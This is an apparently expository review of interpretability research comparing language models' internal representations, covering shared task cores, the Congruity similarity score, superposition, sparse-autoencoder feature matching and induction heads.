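A high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models read the same four tokens. Random three-dimensional subspaces gave correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 for the first two combinations, and cores from an untrained model gave 0.90 and 0.79. Only the third combination clearly separated trained cores (0.95) from untrained cores (0.45) and random subspaces (0.16). Schiffman also aligned the models' full activations and took the three directions that correlated best. These directions were neither necessary nor sufficient, so a similarity score needs to be backed up by an intervention.

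Next, Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts the core's state at each token from its state at the previous one. The token sequence has three informative eigenvalues: 0.75 + 0.25i, 0.75 − 0.25i and 0.5. The complex pair describes information about the current token that shrinks to 79% of its strength at each step while rotating around the ring. All three fitted matrices reproduced the complex pair to two decimal places and gave 0.48 to 0.51 for the third.

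This match shows that the core cleanly records what the model needs to predict, and the interventions show that the model uses this record. The match doesn't show that the networks compute the sequence's dynamics. The tokens themselves follow that pattern, so a core that only recorded the current token would yield the same eigenvalues.

### One axis for singular and plural

The second experiment covers six language models, the largest being the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Each prompt contains a subject and a distracting noun of the opposite grammatical number, as in "The key to the cabinets". The score is the combined logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was".

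The core was a single axis in each model. The table gives the probability that the model favours plural verbs more strongly on a random plural prompt than on a random singular one. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a model that is always wrong scores 0.

| Model | Layer | Intact | Core kept | Core removed | Core flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
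| GPT-2 medium (355M) | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 large (774M) | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Every model did better with only the core than with all its activations, and did worse than chance when the core was removed. The distracting noun probably explains both results. If the rest of the layer still encodes the number of "cabinets", removing the rest helps the model, and relying on it alone leads to the wrong verb.

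The axis also worked for verbs that Schiffman had not used to find it. Flipping the core during text generation made GPT-2 medium write "all men is created equal" and Llama-3.1 write that artificial intelligence "have already made great strides".

For GPT-2 large, Schiffman took the core from the final state, where the score is a fixed linear function of the activations. All the gradients there point the same way, so the result had to be one-dimensional. One layer earlier, the gradients need not align, but the second direction still had only about 1/2,500 of the first one's strength.

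Schiffman then compared where the same prompts fell along each model's axis. Rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.59 to 0.93 between families. But any two axes that separate singular from plural prompts will correlate. If that distinction accounts for 80% of the variation along each axis, the Pearson correlation will be about 0.8 even if the remaining variation is unrelated.

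A stricter comparison first removes the effects of the task's variables, which in IOI sentences are the names' roles and the sentence template. Schiffman reports such a comparison for cores taken at the final word. The three leading correlations between models averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52, compared with 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 when the prompts were shuffled. The models therefore share something beyond the correct answer, though much less than the raw correlations suggest.

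### Carrying an operator from one model to another

The IOI experiment also tested how the core at the second "John" affects the core at the final "to" in the same six models. Each sentence had a partner that repeated the other name, which switched the correct answer.

Let r_S be half the difference between the two sentences' core states at the second name, and r_E the same at the final word. Using only undisturbed activations, Schiffman fitted a matrix A, called an operator, so that r_E ≈ A r_S. Schiffman then replaced the core state at the second name with the partner sentence's and checked whether A predicted the change at the final word. On average, a model's own operator accounted for 77% of the change, ranging from 61% in GPT-2 medium to 87% in GPT-2 small.

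Schiffman tested whether models share the operator by using one model's operator (the source) to predict effects in another model (the target). A linear map translates the target's state at the second name into the source's coordinates. The source's operator then predicts the effect at the final word, and a second linear map translates the prediction back. Schiffman fitted the maps on half of 652 sentence pairs and tested the result on the other half. Over all 30 ordered pairs of models, the source's operator accounted for 60% of the change on average. When Schiffman shuffled the sentences before fitting the maps, it accounted for about 0%.

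GPT-2 small raises this average. Its core at the final word has only two dimensions, and borrowed operators accounted for 89% of the change there. For the other five models, borrowed operators accounted for 55% of the change on average, and the models' own operators accounted for 76%. Part of this success comes from a simple pattern, since the best single fixed direction already predicts some of the change. Borrowed operators removed 49% of the error that this direction left, and the models' own operators removed 69%.

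The transfer is also a weaker test than it appears. Suppose a linear map M_S translates the source's states at the second name into the target's, and M_E does the same at the final word. Since A links the two positions in the source, the target's operator has to be close to M_E A M_S⁻¹. The transfer therefore succeeds almost automatically if the models hold linearly related information at both positions, and its success doesn't show which heads carry the information between them or in how many steps.

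Schiffman also split the signal at the second name into a part specific to the two names and a part that is the same for all names. The shared part apparently records whether the first or second name was repeated. Changing both parts reversed the answer in all six models, but changing only one did not reliably reverse it. Wang and colleagues found a similar mixture of name and position signals later in the circuit in GPT-2 small.

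The cores capture less of the signal on new sentences. With both cores removed, scores on new names and sentence frames were 0.53 to 0.69, compared with at most 0.55 on the prompts used to set the cores' size. The three largest models scored highest. Some of the signal must therefore lie outside the cores, especially in the larger models.

### Is a shared core a shared mechanism?

Any model that chooses the right verb form must represent the subject's number somewhere and let it affect the output. Finding such a variable in two models is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Schiffman draws a related conclusion from the good regulator theorem in control theory, which holds that a system that predicts optimally must contain a model of its environment. If so, cores may agree because they reflect the same data, even if different computations produced them.

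Two of the findings go beyond what the tasks require. A model could have used separate signals for "is" and "has", but one axis controls both. In IOI, all six models carry a usable signal about the repeated name at its second mention and pass it on to the final word. Adhikari's one-layer toy model solves a version of the task without that intermediate step, so its presence in all six language models is a meaningful similarity.

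There are signs, though, that the models work out the values of these variables differently. Some of the agreement prompts were deliberately ungrammatical, such as "There key near the boxes". The GPT-2 models scored about 0.97 on these, at least roughly as well as on grammatical prompts. Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 fell from 0.78–0.90 on grammatical prompts to 0.68–0.77. The models may identify the subject in different ways and then encode its number along a similar axis. The shared axis is very useful for learning how to control verb agreement in a large model, but an explanation of how GPT-2 finds the subject might not carry over to that model.

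### Comparing sets of networks instead of descriptions

The second method, which Sun and Toneva presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), compares whole algorithms. They call an algorithm at a chosen level of detail an "interpretation" and any network it correctly describes an "implementation". Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. A researcher can then compare the two sets of implementations without writing down either algorithm.

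When the equivalence is not exact, Sun and Toneva use the Hausdorff distance to measure how far apart the two sets are. They measure the distance from each network in one set to the closest network in the other, and take the largest of these distances. They then do the same in the opposite direction and keep the larger of the two results. The Hausdorff distance is zero only when every network in each set has a network in the other that is identical or arbitrarily close to it.

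Researchers have to fix the level of detail before comparing two models. Sun and Toneva prove that if the level can vary freely, any two models with the same outputs share a description, because at the coarsest level both turn the input into the output. The comparison would then show only that the models behave alike, as with unrestricted mappings.

### The Congruity algorithm, line by line

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva sample some. Their algorithm, Congruity, takes two models, A and B, and a number of rounds, n:

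1. Set the total s to 0.
2. Make two variants of A by changing components that don't matter for the task. Call them A₁ and A₂.
3. Make two variants of B in the same way, B₁ and B₂.
4. Run all four on the task and collect their hidden activations.
5. Add 1 to s if A₁ is at least as close to A₂ as it is to B₁.
6. Add 1 to s if B₁ is at least as close to B₂ as it is to A₁.
7. After n rounds of steps 2 to 6, return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

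"Close" means a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's with little error. The theory requires this in both directions and doesn't allow the map to stretch the activations, since otherwise a difference in scale alone could make two networks look different.

If A and B run the same algorithm, a variant of A should be no closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so s/n and the score are both near 1. If the algorithms differ, variants of the same model should always be closer to each other than to variants of the other model, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

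Here is an example with four rounds and invented distances:

| Round | A₁ to A₂ | B₁ to B₂ | A₁ to B₁ | Added to s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1 + 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0 + 1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1 + 1 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0 + 1 |

The total is 5, so s/n is 1.25 and the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

The last step can miss a clear difference between A and B because it adds the two kinds of comparison together. Suppose all variants of A are nearly identical, while variants of B lie in many directions around them at a distance of 1. Two variants of B in perpendicular directions are 1.41 apart, so they are further from each other than from A. Step 5 adds 1 in every round and step 6 adds 0, which gives a perfect score of 1 even though the two sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal such cases.

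The score also depends heavily on how the researcher makes the variants. Tiny changes leave each variant almost identical to its sibling, so even two models with the same algorithm could score 0. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that these changes determine how detailed the comparison is.

### Six algorithms with a known answer

To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks whether neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The two algorithms that don't start by sorting look for duplicates by counting or comparing. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any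 count appears twice.

They wrote the algorithms in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be turned directly into transformers. For each algorithm, they trained 100 variants to respond to interventions as the original transformer does. The variants had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads per layer and activations of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high despite these differences in size, and pairs with different algorithms scored low. Comparisons among the four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while comparisons between sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected degrees of resemblance as well as exact matches.

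This is good evidence that the method can work when the variants cover many ways of implementing an algorithm. But Sun and Toneva could train such variants only because they knew the algorithm. With a pretrained language model, they have to alter the model itself to get variants, and the calibration doesn't test that procedure.

### GPT-2 and Pythia on the IOI task

For IOI, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its known IOI circuit with those from a sentence with the names exchanged. They then compared activations on 200 sentences. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between families.

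Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B. Their grouping agrees with the head-level studies they use as a reference, which found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a consistent but somewhat different one across Pythia. But those studies also found that Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads while larger Pythia models do, so two models can match closely even when their heads play different roles. GPT-2 medium, like Pythia, has a head that helps by lowering the wrong name's score, yet on average it matched GPT-2 small. The match score may therefore reflect something other than the circuit.

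Family resemblance is the obvious alternative explanation. Models in one family share their training data, tokenizer and basic design, all of which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use for IOI. Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 labels words by part of speech with how it predicts the next token in ordinary text. Although these tasks are different, the score was 0.48, well above the 0.13 for different families on the same task. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but it looks as if being the same model can matter more than doing the same task. A useful control would be a task that two members of one family solve by different mechanisms. A high Congruity score on that task would reflect the shared family rather than a shared mechanism.

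The experiment also required finding circuits, because Sun and Toneva needed the IOI circuits to know which heads they could safely change. They point out that the method doesn't need a minimal circuit, only a list of components that don't affect the behaviour, and that approximations to patching can supply one with less compute. These approximations are risky for models with redundancy. The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small look unimportant when tested one at a time, so a researcher could alter them and change the mechanism that the variants are supposed to preserve.

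### What the bounds guarantee

Sun and Toneva also try to prove that similar activations imply similar algorithms, and vice versa. Their upper bound on the distance between two interpretations is the sum of the distance between the models' activations, the spread of each interpretation's implementations, and several error terms. If an algorithm has very varied implementations, the bound is large even when the two models' activations match perfectly, so it rules out little.

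The lower bound is meant to show that models with very different activations must have different interpretations:

distance between interpretations ≥ (distance between activations − errors) ÷ (1 + L)

Here L limits how much a change in the circuit can change the activations. One kind of error is how badly a linear map predicts the model's output from each layer's activations, or the activations from the output. The other is how much the two models' outputs differ.

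This bound is trivial. A lemma in the same paper proves, under the same assumptions, that the distance between activations can't exceed the sum of those errors. The numerator is therefore never positive, so the bound only requires a distance to be at least zero or some negative number, which is true of any distance.

The assumption about linear prediction treats every layer's activations as if they could be recovered from the output, and the output from them. In an IOI circuit, the early layers don't yet contain the answer at the final word, and every layer contains much that can't be recovered from the output. The prediction errors are therefore large, which weakens the upper bound too. The theorems also assume that the activations capture everything that matters about the circuit. The case for Congruity therefore depends much more on its experiments than on its theorems.

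### Two verdicts on GPT-2

Schiffman finds structure that GPT-2 shares with other model families on IOI, while Sun and Toneva find a difference. These results don't directly contradict each other, because one study compared GPT-2 with Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and the other compared it with Pythia. Both findings could be right even if they were about the same pair of models.

One reason is that ACE and Congruity use different parts of the network. ACE keeps only the directions that carry the task, at two positions, while Congruity compares the hidden activations as a whole. If two models with 1,000-dimensional layers share a 16-dimensional core, ACE uses only those 16 dimensions, but the other 984 can easily dominate a comparison of all 1,000.

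They also set different standards. A borrowed operator counts as a success if it does much better than one with shuffled alignment, which accounts for almost nothing. Congruity is a much stricter test because the other model has to be about as close to the original as an altered copy of the original is. Schiffman's result could count as a success or a failure, since 60% is far above zero but clearly below the 77% that a model's own operator achieves.

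A researcher could locate the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia by extracting IOI cores from both families, then calculating Congruity using only activations inside those cores. If the score between families rose close to the scores within them, the families would differ mainly in activity that the task doesn't need. If it stayed near 0.13, they would differ in the part that produces the answer, and researchers would need to check an explanation of GPT-2's circuit step by step before applying it to Pythia.

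## Matching features between toy and large models

Comparing whole subspaces doesn't reveal which individual features two models share. A feature is usually a direction in a model's activations, so the obvious approach is to list the directions in both models and pair them up. This is difficult because language models seem to store more features than their layers have dimensions, which forces the directions to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, showed how it can arise in a toy model.

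### Three features in two dimensions

The input to the toy model is a list of n features, x. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the input into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and the transpose of W expands them again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighting each feature by the importance the researchers assigned to it.

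Without ReLU, the best solution keeps only the m most important features. With ReLU, training finds much the same solution if the features are usually active. As features become active less often, the model stores more of them, in overlapping directions.

Suppose three equally important features share two dimensions. The model can place their directions 120 degrees apart, so that the inner product of any two is −½. In the table, b is zero and every active feature has the value 1.

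| Input | Before ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

ReLU removes the interference completely when only one feature is active. When all three are active, their directions cancel and h is zero. An empty input also gives h = 0, so no decoder could distinguish the two inputs.

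If each feature is active independently with probability p, the expected error of superposition is 3p²(1 − p) × ½ + p³ × 3, or 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and always outputting zero for the third has an expected error of p. At p = 0.05, superposition has an error of 0.004 and the alternative 0.05. Superposition is better until p reaches about 0.46, because beyond that features are active together too often.

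Elhage and colleagues also measure what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. They divide the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of all features' squared projections onto that direction, including its own. In the triangle this is 1 ÷ (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Features in their trained models cluster at values like ⅔, ½ for pairs pointing in opposite directions, and ⅖ for pentagons. They suspect that this geometry is at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

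### What superposition predicts about a large model

Some predictions of the toy model would also hold for models without superposition, so confirming them is weak evidence.

| Prediction | Other explanations |
|---|---|
| Single neurons respond to several unrelated features | Perpendicular feature directions that don't line up with the neurons |
| Loss falls as layers get wider | Any code with limited room |
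| The average squared overlap between directions is about 1/width | Random directions |
| One decoder can read back more features than the layer has dimensions | None that gives each feature its own perpendicular direction |
| A feature is misread when particular other features are active, by an amount that depends on their overlap | None that gives each feature its own perpendicular direction |
| Making features rarer increases the number stored | None that simply keeps the most important features |

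Testing whether a layer holds more features than dimensions requires a suitable decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, gives the example of two features stored in one dimension, one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. If each is active 5% of the time, a ReLU decoder explains 95% of each feature's variance, but the best linear decoder explains only half. A linear probe can therefore miss a feature that the model stores and could use.

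A low loss can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues describe a toy network with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. It had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. A later study found that the training set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target outputs. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

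### The test against scaling laws

The most direct comparison with language models so far concerns scaling laws, which describe the regular way loss falls as models grow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a version of the toy model with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. By changing the weight decay, they could make it store all the features or only the most common ones.

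When the model stores only the most common features, its loss comes from the features it drops and depends on how common they are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1), where m is the model's width.

When the model stores every feature, the loss comes instead from overlaps between the features' directions. With many more directions than dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be much below 1/m, so the loss should be roughly proportional to 1/m whatever the feature frequencies. For three very different frequency distributions, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The rule fails when a few features are far more common than the rest. Once α exceeds 1.5, the exponent rises to about 2(α − 1).

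The quantity to compare with language models is therefore the exponent in

loss = C/m^exponent + a part that doesn't depend on width

Liu and colleagues fitted the exponent that relates loss to model width, m, in four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width leaves 53% of the width-dependent loss, compared with a predicted 50%. They also derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published scaling law for the Chinchilla models. In the matrix that produces the logits, the average squared overlap between the directions of different tokens was roughly 1/m, as predicted.

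The close fit is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m. In one, many parts of a network do the same job, and their independent errors average out. Liu and colleagues argue that those theories apply mainly to models with spare capacity, which language models probably don't have. The overlap result is even weaker evidence, because random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m.

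The study also treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examines only the final matrix. Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure the intermediate layers, which contain the features interpretability researchers care about. Wider language models are usually deeper too, so the exponent partly reflects depth. A better test would vary the amount of superposition in language models of the same width, as Liu and colleagues did in the toy model, where more superposition led to a lower loss.

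### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Even if large models do use superposition, a researcher who wants to match individual features first has to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active parts:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here h is the activation vector and f is a much longer list of numbers, called latents. Each latent's direction is its column in W_dec, and the full set of directions is called a dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

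In October 2023, Anthropic published results in its Transformer Circuits Thread from applying this method to a one-layer transformer. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024, researchers were using it on models with billions of parameters.

A latent is only an estimate of a feature. Training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the model itself uses the same units.

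Researchers can train a separate dictionary for each model and pair the latents afterwards, or train one dictionary for both, called a crosscoder. A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text as input and computes a single list of latents, but each latent has a separate output direction for each model. If one direction has almost zero length, the latent appears to exist only in the other model. This isn't reliable evidence of a difference, since Shi and colleagues report that later work traced some apparently exclusive latents to the crosscoder's training objective.

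Another approach converts each model's activations into a common space and trains one sparse autoencoder there. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) did this with 32,768 latents and compared the lists of inputs that most strongly activated each latent in different models. For 590 candidate latents, the median overlap was 0.569, measured as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list had 100 inputs, about 73 would be on both. The conversion into a common space may itself have produced some of this agreement. The paper's text examples come from the high-overlap group, so they make the matches look better than is typical.

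### Pairing features by their activations on shared text

A researcher can match latents from two models by running both models on the same text and checking whether the latents are active on the same tokens. The latents can't be matched by direction, because the models' activations have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this method to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention heads. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents for each layer of both models and recorded the activations on 1 million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they then found the Mamba latent with the most highly correlated activations.

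They also made two comparisons that show how much agreement to expect:

| Second set of latents | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, sparse autoencoders retrained | 0.81 |
| Pythia retrained with a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with retraining Pythia. Matches also tended to occur at the same relative depth.

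Many of the best matches are less interesting than their high correlations suggest. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, and any two models that read the same text receive this information, whatever they do with it. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, so an average over all latents can be high even if the features that matter for an interesting behaviour match poorly. Both models are also small, so the result doesn't show that features in a 160-million-parameter model recur in a frontier model.

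### How well would unrelated features match?

Choosing the best match from many candidates produces high correlations even when nothing matches. Over 100 inputs, the correlation between two unrelated features has a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1. The highest of 10,000 such correlations is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above zero, so the best match will have a correlation of about 0.4.

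More text lowers this baseline. With 1 million independent inputs, the standard deviation of a chance correlation is 0.001, and the highest correlation among the 589,824 latents in Mamba's 24 dictionaries would be only about 0.005. By this calculation, chance can't explain an average correlation of 0.74.

The calculation underestimates chance correlations for rare latents. Suppose every latent is active on just 10 of the 1 million tokens, always at the same strength. A given latent would share one of those tokens with about 59 of the 589,824 candidates by chance, and one shared token in ten gives a correlation of about 0.1, which is 20 times the simple estimate.

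*SharedSAE* (2026) limits this problem in its comparison of separately trained dictionaries by requiring both latents to be active at least 10 times. It also counts tokens on which only one of the two latents is active, since leaving them out would hide real disagreements. Several latents can share a best match, so the result is an upper bound on what any one-to-one pairing could achieve.

The safest baseline is to repeat the whole search after pairing one model's activations with the wrong text. A stricter version swaps activations only between occurrences of the same token. A latent that responds to every "bank" would keep its match, but one that responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers would lose it. The difference between the real search and this stricter baseline shows how much of the match depends on context.

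### Dictionaries for the same model disagree

A feature from a small model may have no match in a large model's dictionary even though the large model has it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They found the best one-to-one pairing of the latents and counted a pair as shared if both its input and output directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared for one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

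The lower figure for Llama may not be due to the model's size, because larger dictionaries agreed less even on the same model. Training for longer and using a sparsity penalty instead of TopK each improved agreement. Many unshared latents were easy to interpret, so being able to interpret a latent doesn't mean another run would find it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller and latents only had to match in their output directions.

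The unstable latents were also less important. They responded mostly to rare surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same subspace. In an artificial dataset with 20 features confined to a plane, each run found the plane but divided it differently. For such features, comparing subspaces makes more sense than comparing directions.

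Stability also helps check whether a dictionary reflects anything the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well.

If only 42% of latents have a match in a dictionary trained on the same model with a different seed, finding matches for 40% in a different model is hardly evidence that the models differ. Researchers should train several dictionaries for each model, even though this takes more compute, and use the same matching rule within and between models. A latent that appears in nearly every dictionary for the small model but in none for the large one is much better evidence of a difference than a single failed match between two dictionaries.

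### One feature can become several

Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several more specific ones, which is known as feature splitting. For example, a latent for apostrophes may become separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts. Since researchers usually train larger dictionaries on larger models, a feature can seem more fine-grained in the larger model only because the dictionary is larger.

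Feature splitting can occur even when the underlying features have no finer parts. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data generated from two features. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents scored better than the best two-latent dictionary on the training objective, which combines reconstruction error and sparsity. In GPT-2 small, they found that the position signal in the IOI task was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme.

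Splitting also makes a real match look poor. Suppose a latent in the small model is active on 1% of tokens, and five latents in the large model each cover a different fifth of those tokens. The best single match then has a correlation of about √(1/5) ≈ 0.45, while the sum of all five has a correlation of 1. Researchers should therefore look for matching groups of latents as well as single ones. Because there are many more possible groups, chance matches are more likely, so researchers should test each group on new text and against random groups of the same size.

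In a related problem, called absorption, a general latent stops responding to some of the inputs it should respond to. Suppose one latent represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "short". If both are active on "short", the sparsity penalty applies twice. If the direction for "short" also encodes the initial S, one latent is enough, and the reconstruction is just as good. Shi and colleagues report a case like this in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where a latent for words beginning with S was silent on "short". The model still represented the first letter, but someone looking for a single matching latent would conclude that the feature was missing there.

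Several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and some representations of numbers are also curved, so not every feature is a single direction. A dictionary may cover such a shape with many latents that each respond to a small part of it, so researchers need to match the shape as a whole.

### Testing a matched pair with an intervention

Two latents can be active on exactly the same text but have different effects. One might make French words more likely while the other only records that the text is in French, and correlating their activations would not distinguish them. How strongly a feature appears in the activations also isn't a reliable guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a proprietary language model in which researchers swapped a small part of one concept's representation for that of another. This part accounted for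 only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

A researcher who claims that two models share a feature should therefore be able to predict the effect of changing it in both. To test the pair of latents for French, the researcher could have both models read the same French passages and subtract each latent's contribution from its model's activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this lowers the log-probability of the correct next word by 2.0 in the small model and 1.6 in the large one, and that removing other equally active latents lowers it by 0.1 in both. If English words also become more likely in both models, the latents probably have the same function. Adding each latent's direction to its model's activations while the models read English should then make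 French words more likely.

As with attention heads, a latent whose removal has almost no effect may be redundant rather than unused. If a feature is split across several latents, the researcher should also try removing the others.

Two models may compute a matched feature differently, as with the shared axis for singular and plural. Wang, Ge and colleagues found many matching features in Pythia and Mamba, but they also found that Mamba often stores information about a token in its running state one position later, when it processes the next token. An explanation of how Pythia moves that information would be wrong for Mamba even if every feature involved had a match.

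## How much of in-context learning induction heads explain

A large model can contain a small model's circuit and still produce most of its behaviour in another way. To show that the circuit explains the behaviour, researchers therefore need to find it in the large model and measure how much of the behaviour is lost without it. Induction heads illustrate the difference between these two steps. Researchers worked out the induction circuit almost completely in tiny models and found heads that behave similarly in models of up to 66 billion parameters. They also proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights.

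### The two-head circuit

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. Call "Mrs" A and "Dursley" B, and treat each as one token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers complete the sequence A B … A with B:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to the token just before it and adds the message "the previous token was A" to B's activation vector.
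2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query for positions that come just after an A. The key at B now contains the message from step 1, so it matches, and the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B's identity into the vector at the second A, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because an earlier head has to put information about A into B's key. The same steps work for any A and B, so researchers look for induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice. They check where each head attends (prefix matching) and whether it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

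These tests show what a head does, but not how it finds the right position. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different method, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the first A and the induction head attends one place further along. Such a head would pass both tests without using the message from step 1. To check for the two-head circuit itself, a researcher has to disable the previous-token heads. When Xu did this in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, accuracy at repeating random sequences fell to zero, while removing random heads did not reduce it. But both models' accuracy was already very low, so the drop was small.

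### Three abilities with one name

Researchers use "in-context learning" for at least three abilities:

- **Literal copying:** the model repeats a sequence that appeared earlier, as in the example above.
- **Few-shot learning:** the model infers a task from a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt.
- **Falling loss:** the model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones.

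Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's average loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens. In trained models with at least two layers, it fell by about 0.4 nats (natural-logarithm units). Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, a typical correct token was about 1.5 times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th.

The difference was nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted tokens better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Larger models are much better at learning tasks from examples, so this measure must miss much of that ability.

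The share of a behaviour that a circuit explains can be estimated by removing it:

share = (score without random heads − score without the circuit) ÷ (intact score − score without useful context)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's few-shot accuracy is 60% with useful examples and 10% with useless ones, a gain of 50 points. Removing random heads lowers accuracy from 60% to 58%, and removing the induction heads lowers it to 55%. The induction heads' share of the gain is the 3-point difference between the two removals divided by 50, or 6%. In the same model, removing random heads could reduce the loss difference from 0.40 nats to 0.38, and removing the induction heads could reduce it to 0.10. Their share of the loss difference would then be 0.28/0.40, or 70%. The shares of different components need not add up to 100%, because one component can compensate for the removal of another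 or depend on its output.

### Six arguments, from small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They offered six arguments that induction heads produce most in-context learning, and graded each one:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
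| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Making induction easier shifts when both appear | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | – |
| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
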